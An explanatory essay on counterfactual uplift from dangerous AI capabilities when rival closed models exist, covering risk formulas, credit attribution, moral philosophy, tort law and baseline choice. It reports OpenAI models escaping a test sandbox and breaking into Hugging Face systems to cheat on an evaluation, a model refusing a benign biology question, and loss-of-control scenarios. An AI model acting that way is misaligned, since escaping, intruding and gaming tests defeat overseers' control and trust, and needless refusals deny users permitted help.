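# Counterfactual uplift when several closed AI models share a dangerous capability

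## What counterfactual uplift means and why rival models complicate it

Counterfactual uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with what they could do without it. That baseline depends on textbooks, search engines and, now that several companies sell models of similar ability, the other models. The idea comes up mainly in debates about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, where developers restrict what their models will help with and someone has to work out what the restrictions achieve.

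Suppose three companies, A, B and C, sell access to equally capable models. Each model can guide a moderately trained person through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus, and at first all three companies allow such requests. Then A starts refusing them. Someone who was using A's model for this purpose may give up, lose a few days, or open an account with B and carry on. If everyone in that position gets equally good help from B or C, A's refusals have prevented nothing. If some of them give up, A's refusals have prevented something, but less than the number of refused requests would suggest. Now suppose B starts refusing too, and then C. Once C refuses, users have no other company to switch to, so C's refusals prevent far more than A's did at the start, even though the models are equally capable and the three policies are identical.

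A situation close to A's arose in September 2026, over a harmless question. For bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked six models to look into a chemical method for selectively breaking open cells in clinical samples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other five, four from rival developers and one an older Anthropic model, answered in between 3 and 27 minutes. Quick graded two of the rivals' reports at 85% and the older Anthropic model's at 75%, so the user lost very little from the refusal. This was only one benign prompt, and models that answered it might well decline to help with a pathogen.

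### Uplift and risk are both comparisons

Uplift, without the adjective, is the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful that a tool provides. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

HAI is how well people do on a task with the model's help, and H is how well they do without AI but with ordinary resources such as web search. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task unaided, H is zero and the ratio goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. They want experiments on people because red-teaming, the more usual exercise, doesn't usually show whether anyone could act on a model's harmful output. In red-teaming, testers try to get the model to produce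 such output, and they tend to stop once it does.

Uplift from the same kind of model can look large or negligible depending on how far along the path from text to harmful action one measures it. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% of the other group, not 47%.) But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on finishing the multistage work at the bench. A trial of that size can't rule out a modest effect, and those models are now more than a year old.

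In both studies and in the ratio above, the comparison group has no AI. If that group also had a rival's model, the experiment would measure counterfactual uplift. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 novices complete a task with a search engine, 50 with A's model and 48 with B's. A's model then has an uplift ratio of 5 against the search engine and about 1.04 against B's model. Both ratios are correct. Companies sometimes write "counterfactual" when they mean a comparison with the internet alone, so it helps to check what the comparison group had. Researchers call that comparison situation the baseline, and the choice of baseline is itself disputed.

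Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, as well as on what a given person can do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), separates absolute risk, the total amount, from marginal risk, the difference from some baseline. If the yearly chance of a certain attack is 2% with A's model on sale and would be 1.9% without it, the absolute risk is 2% and the marginal risk of A's model is 0.1 percentage points. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally easier to estimate, because catastrophes are too rare to allow a reliable estimate of absolute risk.

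Uplift can increase absolute risk in more than one way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine cyberattack scenarios using four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. A model that lets attackers make three times as many attempts triples the expected damage if the other factors, including the chance of success, stay the same, but a trial that records only success rates would not detect this increase.

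Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small marginal risks also accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the risk rises by 63% in total.

### Safeguards and the rules behind them

Safeguards are a developer's measures to stop or detect harmful use. They include training a model to decline requests, classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers), account monitoring, and checks on who the customer is. A refusal policy is the developer's set of rules on which requests its model declines, and for whom. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, shows what one might look like in biology. SecureBio sorts 542 test prompts by who it thinks should have access, separating a narrow band of catastrophic topics that developers should restrict, risky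 research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone.

Developers usually tie the strength of their safeguards to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that they have said requires stronger protection. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding triggered stronger safeguards during development and before release. Developers set out such thresholds, and the tests and responses that go with them, in a document called a safety framework. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by late 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety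 Report 2025* (2025).

Some thresholds are already comparative. Amazon's, which Williams and colleagues quote, concerns "material uplift" beyond public research or existing tools, with internet search as the example. If "existing tools" include a competitor's chatbot, a model can fall below the threshold because of what another company sells.

### Why it matters that the rivals are closed

The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. Users can also remove the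 safeguards from a downloaded copy, and the developer can't see them do it.

The developer of a closed model still controls it after launch and can send every user a fix at once. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, lists other options: limiting risky features to trusted users, rolling back to an earlier version, or withdrawing the model. Developers do use such controls. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

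Because B's and C's models are closed, A can't assume that the help they give will stay the same. If B's model were open-weight, A could treat its help as more or less fixed. But B's closed model gives that help only because B has decided to allow it or hasn't yet stopped it, and B may change that next month. An estimate of A's counterfactual uplift can therefore go out of date. SecureBio began re-running its prompts on models from ten developers in October 2026. Most results stayed flat for the month, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. This isn't evidence that the model became laxer on dangerous questions, but it shows that a refusal policy can shift noticeably after release.

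Company A can correctly say that its refusals achieve little while B and C answer, and B and C can each correctly say the same of their own refusals. Yet if all three refused, it would make a real difference. The argument "they could get it anyway" describes a constraint when the rival models are open-weight, but when they are closed it partly describes the choices of other companies, which may be making the same argument about A.

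### Three questions that people run together

Much confusion about counterfactual uplift comes from treating three questions as one. How much harm could a determined person do with the model if its safeguards were off? How much does selling the model add to the risk, given its safeguards and everything else available? How much harm do its safeguards prevent, compared with selling the same model without them? The table gives rough answers for company A. It assumes that the models are equally capable, that refusals always hold and that switching between models is easy, none of which is quite true.

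| Situation | How dangerous is A's model? | How much does selling it add? | How much do A's refusals prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has such a model, and it answers | Very | A lot | Nothing, as there are none |
| Only A has such a model, and it refuses | Very | Little | A lot |
| B and C answer; A refuses | Very | Little | Little |
| B and C refuse; A refuses too | Very | Little | A lot |
| B and C refuse; A answers | Very | A lot | Nothing, as there are none |

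The answer about danger is the same in every row because it concerns only the model. The other two answers depend on what A does and, where there are rivals, on what they do. "Selling this model adds little risk" can be true either because A's refusals hold or because B and C would supply the help anyway. Only in the second case could A drop its refusals without much consequence. When a release adds little risk, its safeguards may be the reason, so the low added risk doesn't show that they were unnecessary. Putting numbers on these entries requires a formula that accounts for refusals that sometimes fail and for the fact that not all users switch models.

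### Which harms the argument covers

Everything so far has concerned misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Rivals matter most for misuse because a person whom A turns away can switch to B, and an attacker may need only one model that will help. NIST's draft guidance covers only the additional misuse risk that a model introduces, and excludes accidents. Even for misuse, people may not manage to switch. A would-be attacker might not know which model would help, and might simply stay with the best-known one.

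Accidents are harms from a model behaving in ways nobody intended, such as bad medical advice or a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions. The people harmed were not looking for the most dangerous model on the market. They were using whichever one they had. Williams and colleagues argue that these risks grow with the number of people exposed, so that if B has weak protections and A weakens its own to match, A's customers are now at risk as well as B's. B's poor record does nothing to protect them. (A customer who merely moves from B to an equally careless A is no worse off, so what counts is total exposure and not the number of companies.)

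Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. An incident in July 2026 partly illustrates how this differs from misuse. Musheno recounts that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. No customer had asked for the break-in, so there was no one who could have turned to a rival model if refused. The existence of equally able models at other companies did not make the intrusion less harmful.

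Williams and colleagues give the example of a risky model that carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, where a second such model could double the probability. If the two chances are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, and ten such models would bring it to about 9.6%. Misuse under perfect switching is different, because a second equally helpful model gives an attacker nothing new. Models that share training methods may also share flaws and so tend to fail together, which would put the chance of at least one event below 1.99%. Williams and colleagues worry more that the calculation understates the risk, because several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies and be harder to bring back under control than any one of them alone.

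## Calculating what one lab's restriction changes

A simple formula can account for safeguards that sometimes fail and people who don't switch models. The numbers below are illustrative and don't estimate any real company's safeguards.

Each lab's model has a leak rate, q: the chance that a determined attacker gets harmful help from it despite its safeguards. A share s of attackers will try every model if they have to. The rest try one model and give up if it refuses, and equal numbers of them start with each lab. With three labs, A, B and C, the chance that an attacker gets help is

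P = s × [1 − (1 − qA)(1 − qB)(1 − qC)] + (1 − s) × (qA + qB + qC) / 3

The three multiplied terms give the chance that every model refuses, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one helps. The last term is the average leak rate, which is what an attacker who tries only one model faces.

Suppose 70% of attackers switch models, so s = 0.7, and the leak rate is 0.9 at a lax lab and 0.1 at a strict one. If all three labs are lax, a switcher gets no help only if all three models refuse, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. An attacker who tries only one model gets help 90% of the time. The overall share of attackers who get help is therefore 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 96.9%.

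| Strict labs | Switchers who get help | Non-switchers who get help | All attackers who get help | Fall from the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 90.0% | 96.9% | – |
| One | 99.1% | 63.3% | 88.4% | 8.6 |
| Two | 91.9% | 36.7% | 75.3% | 13.0 |
| Three | 27.1% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 53.4 |

(The falls come from unrounded figures.) The last lab to restrict achieves about six times as much as the first.

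To see where each fall comes from, suppose one lab lowers its leak rate by an amount d while the others stay as they are. P then falls by

d × [s × (chance that both other models refuse) + (1 − s) / 3]

For the first lab to restrict, this is 0.8 × [0.7 × 0.01 + 0.1], or 8.6 points. Attackers who don't switch account for 8.0 of those points and switchers for only 0.6, because a switcher whom A refuses will almost certainly get help from B or C. For the last lab to restrict, non-switchers still account for 8.0 points, but switchers account for 45.4.

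So the case for being the first to restrict depends mainly on how many attackers won't switch to another lab's model, which someone has to measure. The first restriction would remove 0.8 points if every attacker switched and 13.7 if only half did. The result also depends on the assumption that non-switchers are spread evenly across the labs. If 60% of them went to A because it had the best-known model, A's restriction would remove 15.0 points even with both rivals lax.

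### What happens when the assumptions fail

A switcher who tries the models of three strict labs still has a 27.1% chance of getting help, even though each model leaks only 10% of the time. With five strict labs, the chance would be 41%.

That arithmetic treats the tries as independent, and they may not be, because the same trick for getting round safeguards could work on every model. In the extreme case, a trick beats either all the strict models or none of them. A switcher's chance of getting help is then the highest leak rate available, and three strict labs leave 10% of attackers with help instead of 22.0%. The first two restrictions remove 8.0 points each, all from non-switchers, and the third removes 64.0.

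This version leaves every lab's leak rate unchanged, but in the extreme case, correlation means an attacker gains nothing by trying more than one model. A newly discovered technique that defeats all safeguards, strict or lax, would raise every lab's leak rate. If 20% of attackers had such a technique, 37.6% of attackers would get help even with three strict labs, and every restriction would lose a fifth of its value.

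Labs' models also differ in ability. One can multiply each leak rate by the chance that the model's help is good enough for the task. Suppose A's help always is, while B's and C's is good enough half the time. If A restricts first, it removes 24.9 points rather than 8.6. If B restricts first, it removes only 5.5. And if B's and C's models can't do the task at all, A's restriction removes 64 points, however lax the rivals are. (The halves here are independent. If the tasks that defeat B's model also defeat C's, A's restriction matters more.)

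The last assumption is that one helpful model is enough. Williams and colleagues give three conditions that would let a company match a rival's weaker safeguards without adding to misuse risk, and they think this one is the least likely to hold. Attackers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths than by using any one of them alone. The table shows how much the answer depends on this assumption. In its last two rows, attackers who try only one model never succeed.

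| What the attacker needs | First restriction removes | Second removes | Third removes | Attackers still helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one model | 8.6 points | 13.0 points | 53.4 points | 22.0% |
| Any one model, leaks fully correlated | 8.0 | 8.0 | 64.0 | 10.0% |
| Any two models | 10.1 | 45.9 | 10.1 | 2.0% |
| All three models | 45.4 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.1% |

When a task needs all three models, the first lab to restrict accounts for nearly all the reduction in uplift, and the last for almost none. Whether a lab's refusals are pointless while rivals still answer therefore depends on the task as well as the rivals. One helpful model is probably enough to answer a single factual question, but it may not be enough for a long project.

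### Dividing the credit among several labs

In the simplest version of the problem, every attacker who is refused switches to another model, lax models always help, and strict models never do. A restriction by one lab then changes nothing, while restrictions by all three labs stop every attacker.

The same thing happens with moving vehicles and robots. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) scores an agent by how much its movement limits what another agent can do. When two agents accelerate towards a third standing between them, both score zero for trapping it, because either would have hit it without the other. The paper acknowledges that a measure built for individuals can't handle such cases and points to measures of group responsibility instead.

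Leave-one-out attribution credits each lab with the difference it makes while the others' policies stay fixed. In the main example also, these contributions don't add up to the labs' combined effect. If all three labs are lax, each would remove 8.6 points by restricting alone, for a total of 25.7, but all three restricting together would remove 75.0. If all three are strict, each would add 53.4 points by turning lax alone, for a total of 160, but all three turning lax together would add only 75.0.

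The Shapley value is a standard way to make the parts add up. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), economists first designed it to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who had jointly created it. One lists every order in which the labs could restrict, notes what each lab adds at the moment it joins, and averages:

Shapley value of lab i = average, over all orders, of [v(labs before i, plus i) − v(labs before i)]

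Here v is the number of points that a given set of strict labs removes. Three labs can join in six orders. Each lab comes first in two, second in two and last in two, so each lab's share is (8.6 + 13.0 + 53.4) / 3, or 25.0 points, and the three shares add up to the full 75.0. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the same method to divide a group's blame among its members, and notes that Ferey and Dehez had applied it in 2016 to lawsuits in which the damage one party does depends on what earlier parties did.

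A figure like 25.0 could be useful for splitting the cost of a joint safeguard, but it is a poor guide to what a lab should do. An example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows why. A hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people are ready to stand on a platform, which is enough to save them all. You could join the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. As one of five rescuers, you could claim a fifth of the hundred lives, or twenty, which is more than ten. But the four would save the miners without you, so if you joined them, you would save no one and the ten others would die.

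The value of a lab's decision to restrict similarly depends on how the other labs will respond. If B and C will stay lax whatever A does, A's restriction is worth 8.6 points, and a different precaution worth 10 points would be a better use of the same money. If B and C will follow A's lead, the decision is worth 75.0 points, so 25.0 is the wrong figure in either case.

### Three developers and a catastrophe

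An online argument about marginal risk involved the same distinction between a developer's share of the total risk and how much that developer changes the total. A critic of the concept reasoned that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, the critic argued, a third or a tenth of it is still unacceptable.

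A commenter replied with a counterexample. In it, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance of having aligned its system well enough by then to prevent that. Each is equally likely to be first, and the first system determines the outcome, because a well-aligned one would prevent later disasters. The chance that at least one developer builds such a system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the chance of doom is 0.9 times that, or 89.28%. With two developers, the chance of doom is 86.4%.

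The first developer therefore adds 72 points, the second adds 14.4, and the third adds 2.88, far less than a third of the total. The critic accepted this correction and added, correctly, that dividing the total equally works better when the individual risks are small. If three developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would add 0.98 of the total 2.97 points, almost exactly a third.

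This is a weak defence of the third developer. It adds little risk only because the risk was already very high, and the same calculation could be used to excuse a fourth and a fifth. The example also assumes that a third competitor doesn't change how the other two behave. If the extra competition made everyone hurry, and the chance of alignment fell from 10% to 5%, the probability of doom would rise to 94.2% and the third developer would have added 7.8 percentage points. If the developers' chances of success were correlated, the third would add less than 2.88 points. The commenter acknowledged that comparing three developers with two leaves out the possibility that all of them agree to stop.

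### "If I don't, someone else will"

The critic also objected on moral grounds that other people's recklessness doesn't usually excuse one's own. Philosophers have found this surprisingly hard to defend. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* opens with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would do better not to pursue such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover replies that if this is a good excuse, it is hard to think of a wicked act it wouldn't cover, since someone can always be found to work as a hired killer.

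Glover thinks that acts should be judged by their consequences, so he can't simply call the excuse disgraceful. He first distinguishes acts that make a small difference from acts that make none. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead of taking one villager's whole lunch. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the food is gone. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, which is equivalent to taking one lunch.

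Refusals described as pointless often make a small difference rather than none. If a thousand people sought help with an attack, the first lab's 8.6-point reduction would prevent about 86 of them from getting it. That reduction still matters even though 884 others would get help.

But the bean argument works only where harm comes in degrees. It gives no reason to vote in an election that one side was going to win anyway, or to refuse a request when every attacker switches and the next model always helps. Glover appeals to side effects in those cases. The scientist who declines the weapons job can do something more useful, and may make such work a little less respectable among colleagues. One person's conduct can also start what he calls a spiral, in which each person who acts makes the next more likely to act. Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough, and that an obscure scientist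 with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. A leading AI lab is well known, so the side effects of its choices are likely to be larger, for better or worse.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't support the objection either, because the answer depends on how one describes the act, a point Glover borrows from the philosopher David Lyons. The result would be bad if every lab dropped its refusals, but no worse than before if every lab did so only when its rivals were certain to supply the same help anyway. Once the description includes all the relevant facts, the question gives the same answer as asking about one lab's own effect.

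Allowing the excuse at all may also be risky. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises this part of the paper as saying that people who accepted the principle would use bad arguments to persuade themselves that their own conduct made no difference. A company with a commercial interest in that conclusion seems likely to do this.

Parfit's 1984 reply is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. To exclude bystanders, Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the simplest version of the lab problem, that group is A, B and C, and it doesn't include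 a fourth lab that always refuses.

Parfit later took this back. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now held that the two shooters act wrongly together, but that neither acts wrongly individually if we consider only what actually happens. Whether each deserves blame depends on what he had reason to believe. If each thought he was the only one shooting, both attempted murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because his agreement made the other's shot more likely. On this account, labs that agreed to drop their refusals would be more open to blame than labs that each did so independently.

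The draft also has a practical test. Parfit pictures outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. In a "flat valley", nobody can climb alone, but trying does no harm and will succeed if enough others try, so one should try if there is any chance that others will. If trying alone makes things even slightly worse, a bare chance is no longer enough. Refusals do some harm, since they also turn away legitimate scientists. So for the later Parfit, whether a lab should restrict would depend on how likely the others are to follow and how much harm restricting alone would do, which is close to Glover's final view.

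*Overdetermination and Obligation* offers another reply, which rejects Parfit's earlier appeal to groups and focuses instead on the intentions of the people acting. On that view, a lab's reasons for relaxing its safeguards would matter even if the same number of attackers got help either way.

### When the law drops the "but-for" test

Courts face the same problem when they assign liability. They usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is a form of leave-one-out attribution. Williams and colleagues give an example in which this test fails. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, none of which provides protection, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, because four of the five would have had to protect the worker to prevent the disease.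 Williams and colleagues say that courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

The best-known exception to the but-for test comes from *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920). Sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin, and the combined fire burned the plaintiff's property. *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* (Kohn, 2022) explains that the court treated the railway as a cause even though the other fire would have done all the damage by itself. The American Law Institute adopted this approach in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US common law. Under section 27, if each of several acts would have caused the harm without the others, each counts as a cause.

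The Supreme Court of Virginia applied that reasoning to asbestos. A state trooper had spent years watching mechanics blow dust out of car brakes, had probably also met asbestos in a shipyard in the 1940s, and died after developing mesothelioma. Millette (2013), in *Ford Motor Company v. Walter E. Boomer*, wrote for the court that each exposure counts as a cause if it was more likely than not sufficient to produce the disease. Other sufficient exposures are no defence, whether innocent or negligent. The opinion quotes the Restatement's reason: without such a rule, a victim of two wrongdoers would be worse off than a victim of one. (The trooper's estate didn't win outright. The court overturned the jury's award because the trial judge had used a vaguer test, and sent the case back.)

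Virginia's rule wouldn't settle the five-mines example, though, because no single mine was sufficient, and the court declined to adopt a separate approach for mesothelioma that covers exposures which reach a dangerous dose only in combination. Lando and Schweizer, in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, describe the same structure with three people who push a car over a cliff when two would have been enough, so that no single push is necessary or sufficient. For such cases, the Restatement uses a broader test, under which an act counts as a cause if it was part of a set of causes that were sufficient together. An attack that needed help from any two of three models would be such a case.

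According to Garmisa (2021), the highest court in Massachusetts found the but-for test right for most cases, including those with several alleged causes, and was persuaded by the Restatement's reasons for dropping the vaguer "substantial factor" test. Weigand (2019), in *The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that the looser tests can make someone liable whose conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. Sebok, in *Damages*, reports that when two wrongful causes cause damage at the same time, a later part of the Restatement makes both parties liable for all or part of it, but takes no position when one of the causes was innocent. A lab whose rival had behaved lawfully might therefore be in a better position than one whose rival had also been negligent.

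The fire analogy only partly fits AI misuse. Both fires burned the property, but an attacker who gets everything needed from B's model has usually had nothing from A's or C's, so those models are more like fires that nobody lit. B could still argue that the attacker would have gone to A, but section 27 wasn't written for causes that never operated. The analogy fits better when several models contributed to the harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of intimate images of a person made without consent.

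They think a company faces the greatest legal exposure if it recognises a risk, puts safeguards in place, and later weakens them because a competitor's are weaker. Such a company could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the harm.

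## Choosing the baseline against which risk is measured

The calculations so far compare a world where one lab restricts its model with a world where it doesn't, with rivals' models on sale in both. Someone deciding whether a new model is dangerous could instead use a world without AI as the baseline, and might well reach the opposite conclusion.

Suppose company A tests a new model on a planning task that anyone trying to make a biological weapon would have to complete. Six groups of 100 novices each attempt the task. One group uses the new model, and 60 of its members succeed. Each of the other five groups has something different. None of the models refuses to help. The numbers are invented.

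| What the comparison group has | Successes out of 100 | What A's new model adds | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine and no AI | 8 | 52 points | 7.5 |
| The best model of 2023 | 12 | 48 points | 5.0 |
| A's previous model | 40 | 20 points | 1.5 |
| The best rival closed model | 59 | 1 point | 1.02 |
| The best open-weight model | 45 | 15 points | 1.33 |

Developer A could truthfully report either that its model makes novices seven and a half times as likely to succeed or that it adds one percentage point to their chance of success.

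*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) sorts baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which type they use, so a reader may not know what "little added risk" is measured against.

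*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world without language models. It estimates the risk of each scenario from past incidents, historical rates and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. Loss of control is an exception, because that risk doesn't exist without AI and so all of it counts as added. A baseline fixed at 2023 is similar but includes the weaker models of that year. Such a baseline is hard to recreate in a 2026 experiment, because search engines now show AI-written answers even to a group given only internet access.

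Comparing a model with its predecessor shows what an update changed. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. This baseline is useful for deciding what to test again. Tse and colleagues recommend re-testing the affected parts of a system whenever its training data, tools or release method change materially. But the baseline moves forward with every release, and the comparison doesn't show whether the predecessor was already too dangerous.

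The most risk-enabling model isn't always the most capable one, because a capable model may refuse to help. Suppose the rival model in the table refuses 90% of the people who ask for this kind of help, and those people all use the open-weight model instead. About 46 of the 100 would then succeed. If A's new model never refused, it would add 14 points rather than one. If there were no useful open-weight model and the people refused had to use a search engine, only 13 of the 100 would succeed and A's model would add 47 points. A post-AI baseline therefore has to account for rivals' safeguards as well as their models' abilities.

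An open-weight model is a firmer baseline than a closed one because nobody can withdraw it, though the baseline still rises as better open-weight models are released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, much of what only closed models can do today will be permanently available within about a year.

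### The case for counting what already exists

The argument for a post-AI baseline grew out of a dispute about open-weight models. In December 2023, policymakers were considering licences for AI developers and liability for harm done with their models. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) replied that such rules would probably burden open developers most. It said the critical question was how much risk open models added beyond that posed by closed models or older technology, and it found little evidence that they added any.

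*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a six-step procedure for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. One of the paper's examples is an open model that gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens, which is less alarming because the same information is on the internet. Another is phishing emails, which spam filters can catch whether a person or a model wrote them.

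The procedure doesn't always favour open models. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images, but Kapoor and colleagues found that open models made it much easier for non-experts to produce them of specific people, and that this had already caused clear harm. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps, and five left out at least one. Those five can't show by themselves that open models add risk, though the omissions don't make them wrong. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, calls an MIT study a cautionary tale because it assessed open models without comparing them with closed models or web search.

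This approach is appealing because it isolates what a decision can change. If attackers can easily get identical help elsewhere, a classifier on A's model is expensive and obstructs legitimate scientists without stopping attackers. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, and that a company might well ask why it should pay for safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer.

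Tse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to open-weight releases. They recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for a release that exceeds the best closed models, standardised tests for one that matches them, and lighter measures for one well below. A model with fixed abilities could therefore move from the strictest group to the lightest within a year or two, only because closed models had improved. They limit this by also setting "red lines", levels of danger at which a developer should suspend a release.

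Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards can fail. But much of the existing risk they count comes from resources such as Wikipedia and Photoshop, which, unlike help from a rival's closed model, will remain available whatever AI companies decide.

### How small increases add up

Chen and Alaga's main objection to post-AI baselines is that each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Increases of 5% compound, as the earlier ten-release example showed. If the risk starts at 100 in arbitrary units and each release may add up to 5% to the risk left by the last, then after twelve releases it can reach

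100 × 1.05¹² = 179.6

Suppose the risk starts at 100, and each release may add up to 5% to the level just before it. After twelve releases that each add 5%, the risk has risen by about 80%, although every release stayed within the limit. If three companies each release four models a year, this takes one year. With the baseline fixed at 100, the same 5% limit would have stopped the second release, which takes the total to 110.25.

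The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the warning comes from the companies that make these comparisons. The paper adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

The critic in the three-developer argument points out in the post *marginal risk is bs* that a developer can get under any limit on the risk from a single release by taking smaller steps. Under the 5% rule, a model that is 20% riskier than anything on the market would fail, but the developer could reach the same level in four releases. The critic also notes that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the monthly increase is about 10%. At that rate, the risk would more than triple in a year. The critic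 suggests that one could limit the rate of increase instead, but had not seen anyone propose it. If the whole industry could add only 5% a year, the 80% rise would take twelve years rather than one, though someone would have to divide the allowance among the companies.

The twelve-release calculation is a worst case. It assumes that every release uses its full allowance, that society's defences don't improve, and that each model is slightly more capable than the last. If an attacker needs only one helpful model, a release that just matches the best one available adds almost no risk. But labs do try to overtake one another, and each time one succeeds, it raises the baseline for the next release.

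Increases this small are also very hard to detect. In the invented test, A's model and the best rival's differ by one success in 100. With 100 people in each group, that result is compatible with A's model being anywhere from about 13 points worse to 15 points better. A trial would need around 4,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 59% to 62%, about one 5% step. The 52-point difference from the search-engine group would be obvious in a small trial. But a company that runs a trial much smaller than 4,200 per group and finds "no significant difference" from a rival's model hasn't shown that its release stays within such a limit.

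A fixed baseline has drawbacks of its own. The Frontier Model Forum says it could put careful developers at a disadvantage, and that they might be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards. Risk also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, the risk would rise above its 2023 level even if no company released another model.

### Railways, aircraft and laboratories

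Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones. In European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The name comes from the French for "globally at least as good", where "globally" means "overall". According to STRMTG, the French government's safety service for guided transport, a 2003 decree sets a similar rule, requiring new urban guided transport systems to be "globally at least equivalent".

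GAMAB doesn't lead to risk creep, at least for each system taken separately, because the permitted increase is zero. Twelve new systems in a row leave the standard where it was or raise it. Its reference point is different as well. A railway engineer has to match the state of the art, whereas a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models on the market. An AI company that followed GAMAB would have to make its safeguards at least as good as the best existing ones. (Even GAMAB doesn't hold the total constant, since a second tram line that is exactly as safe as the first will still have accidents of its own.)

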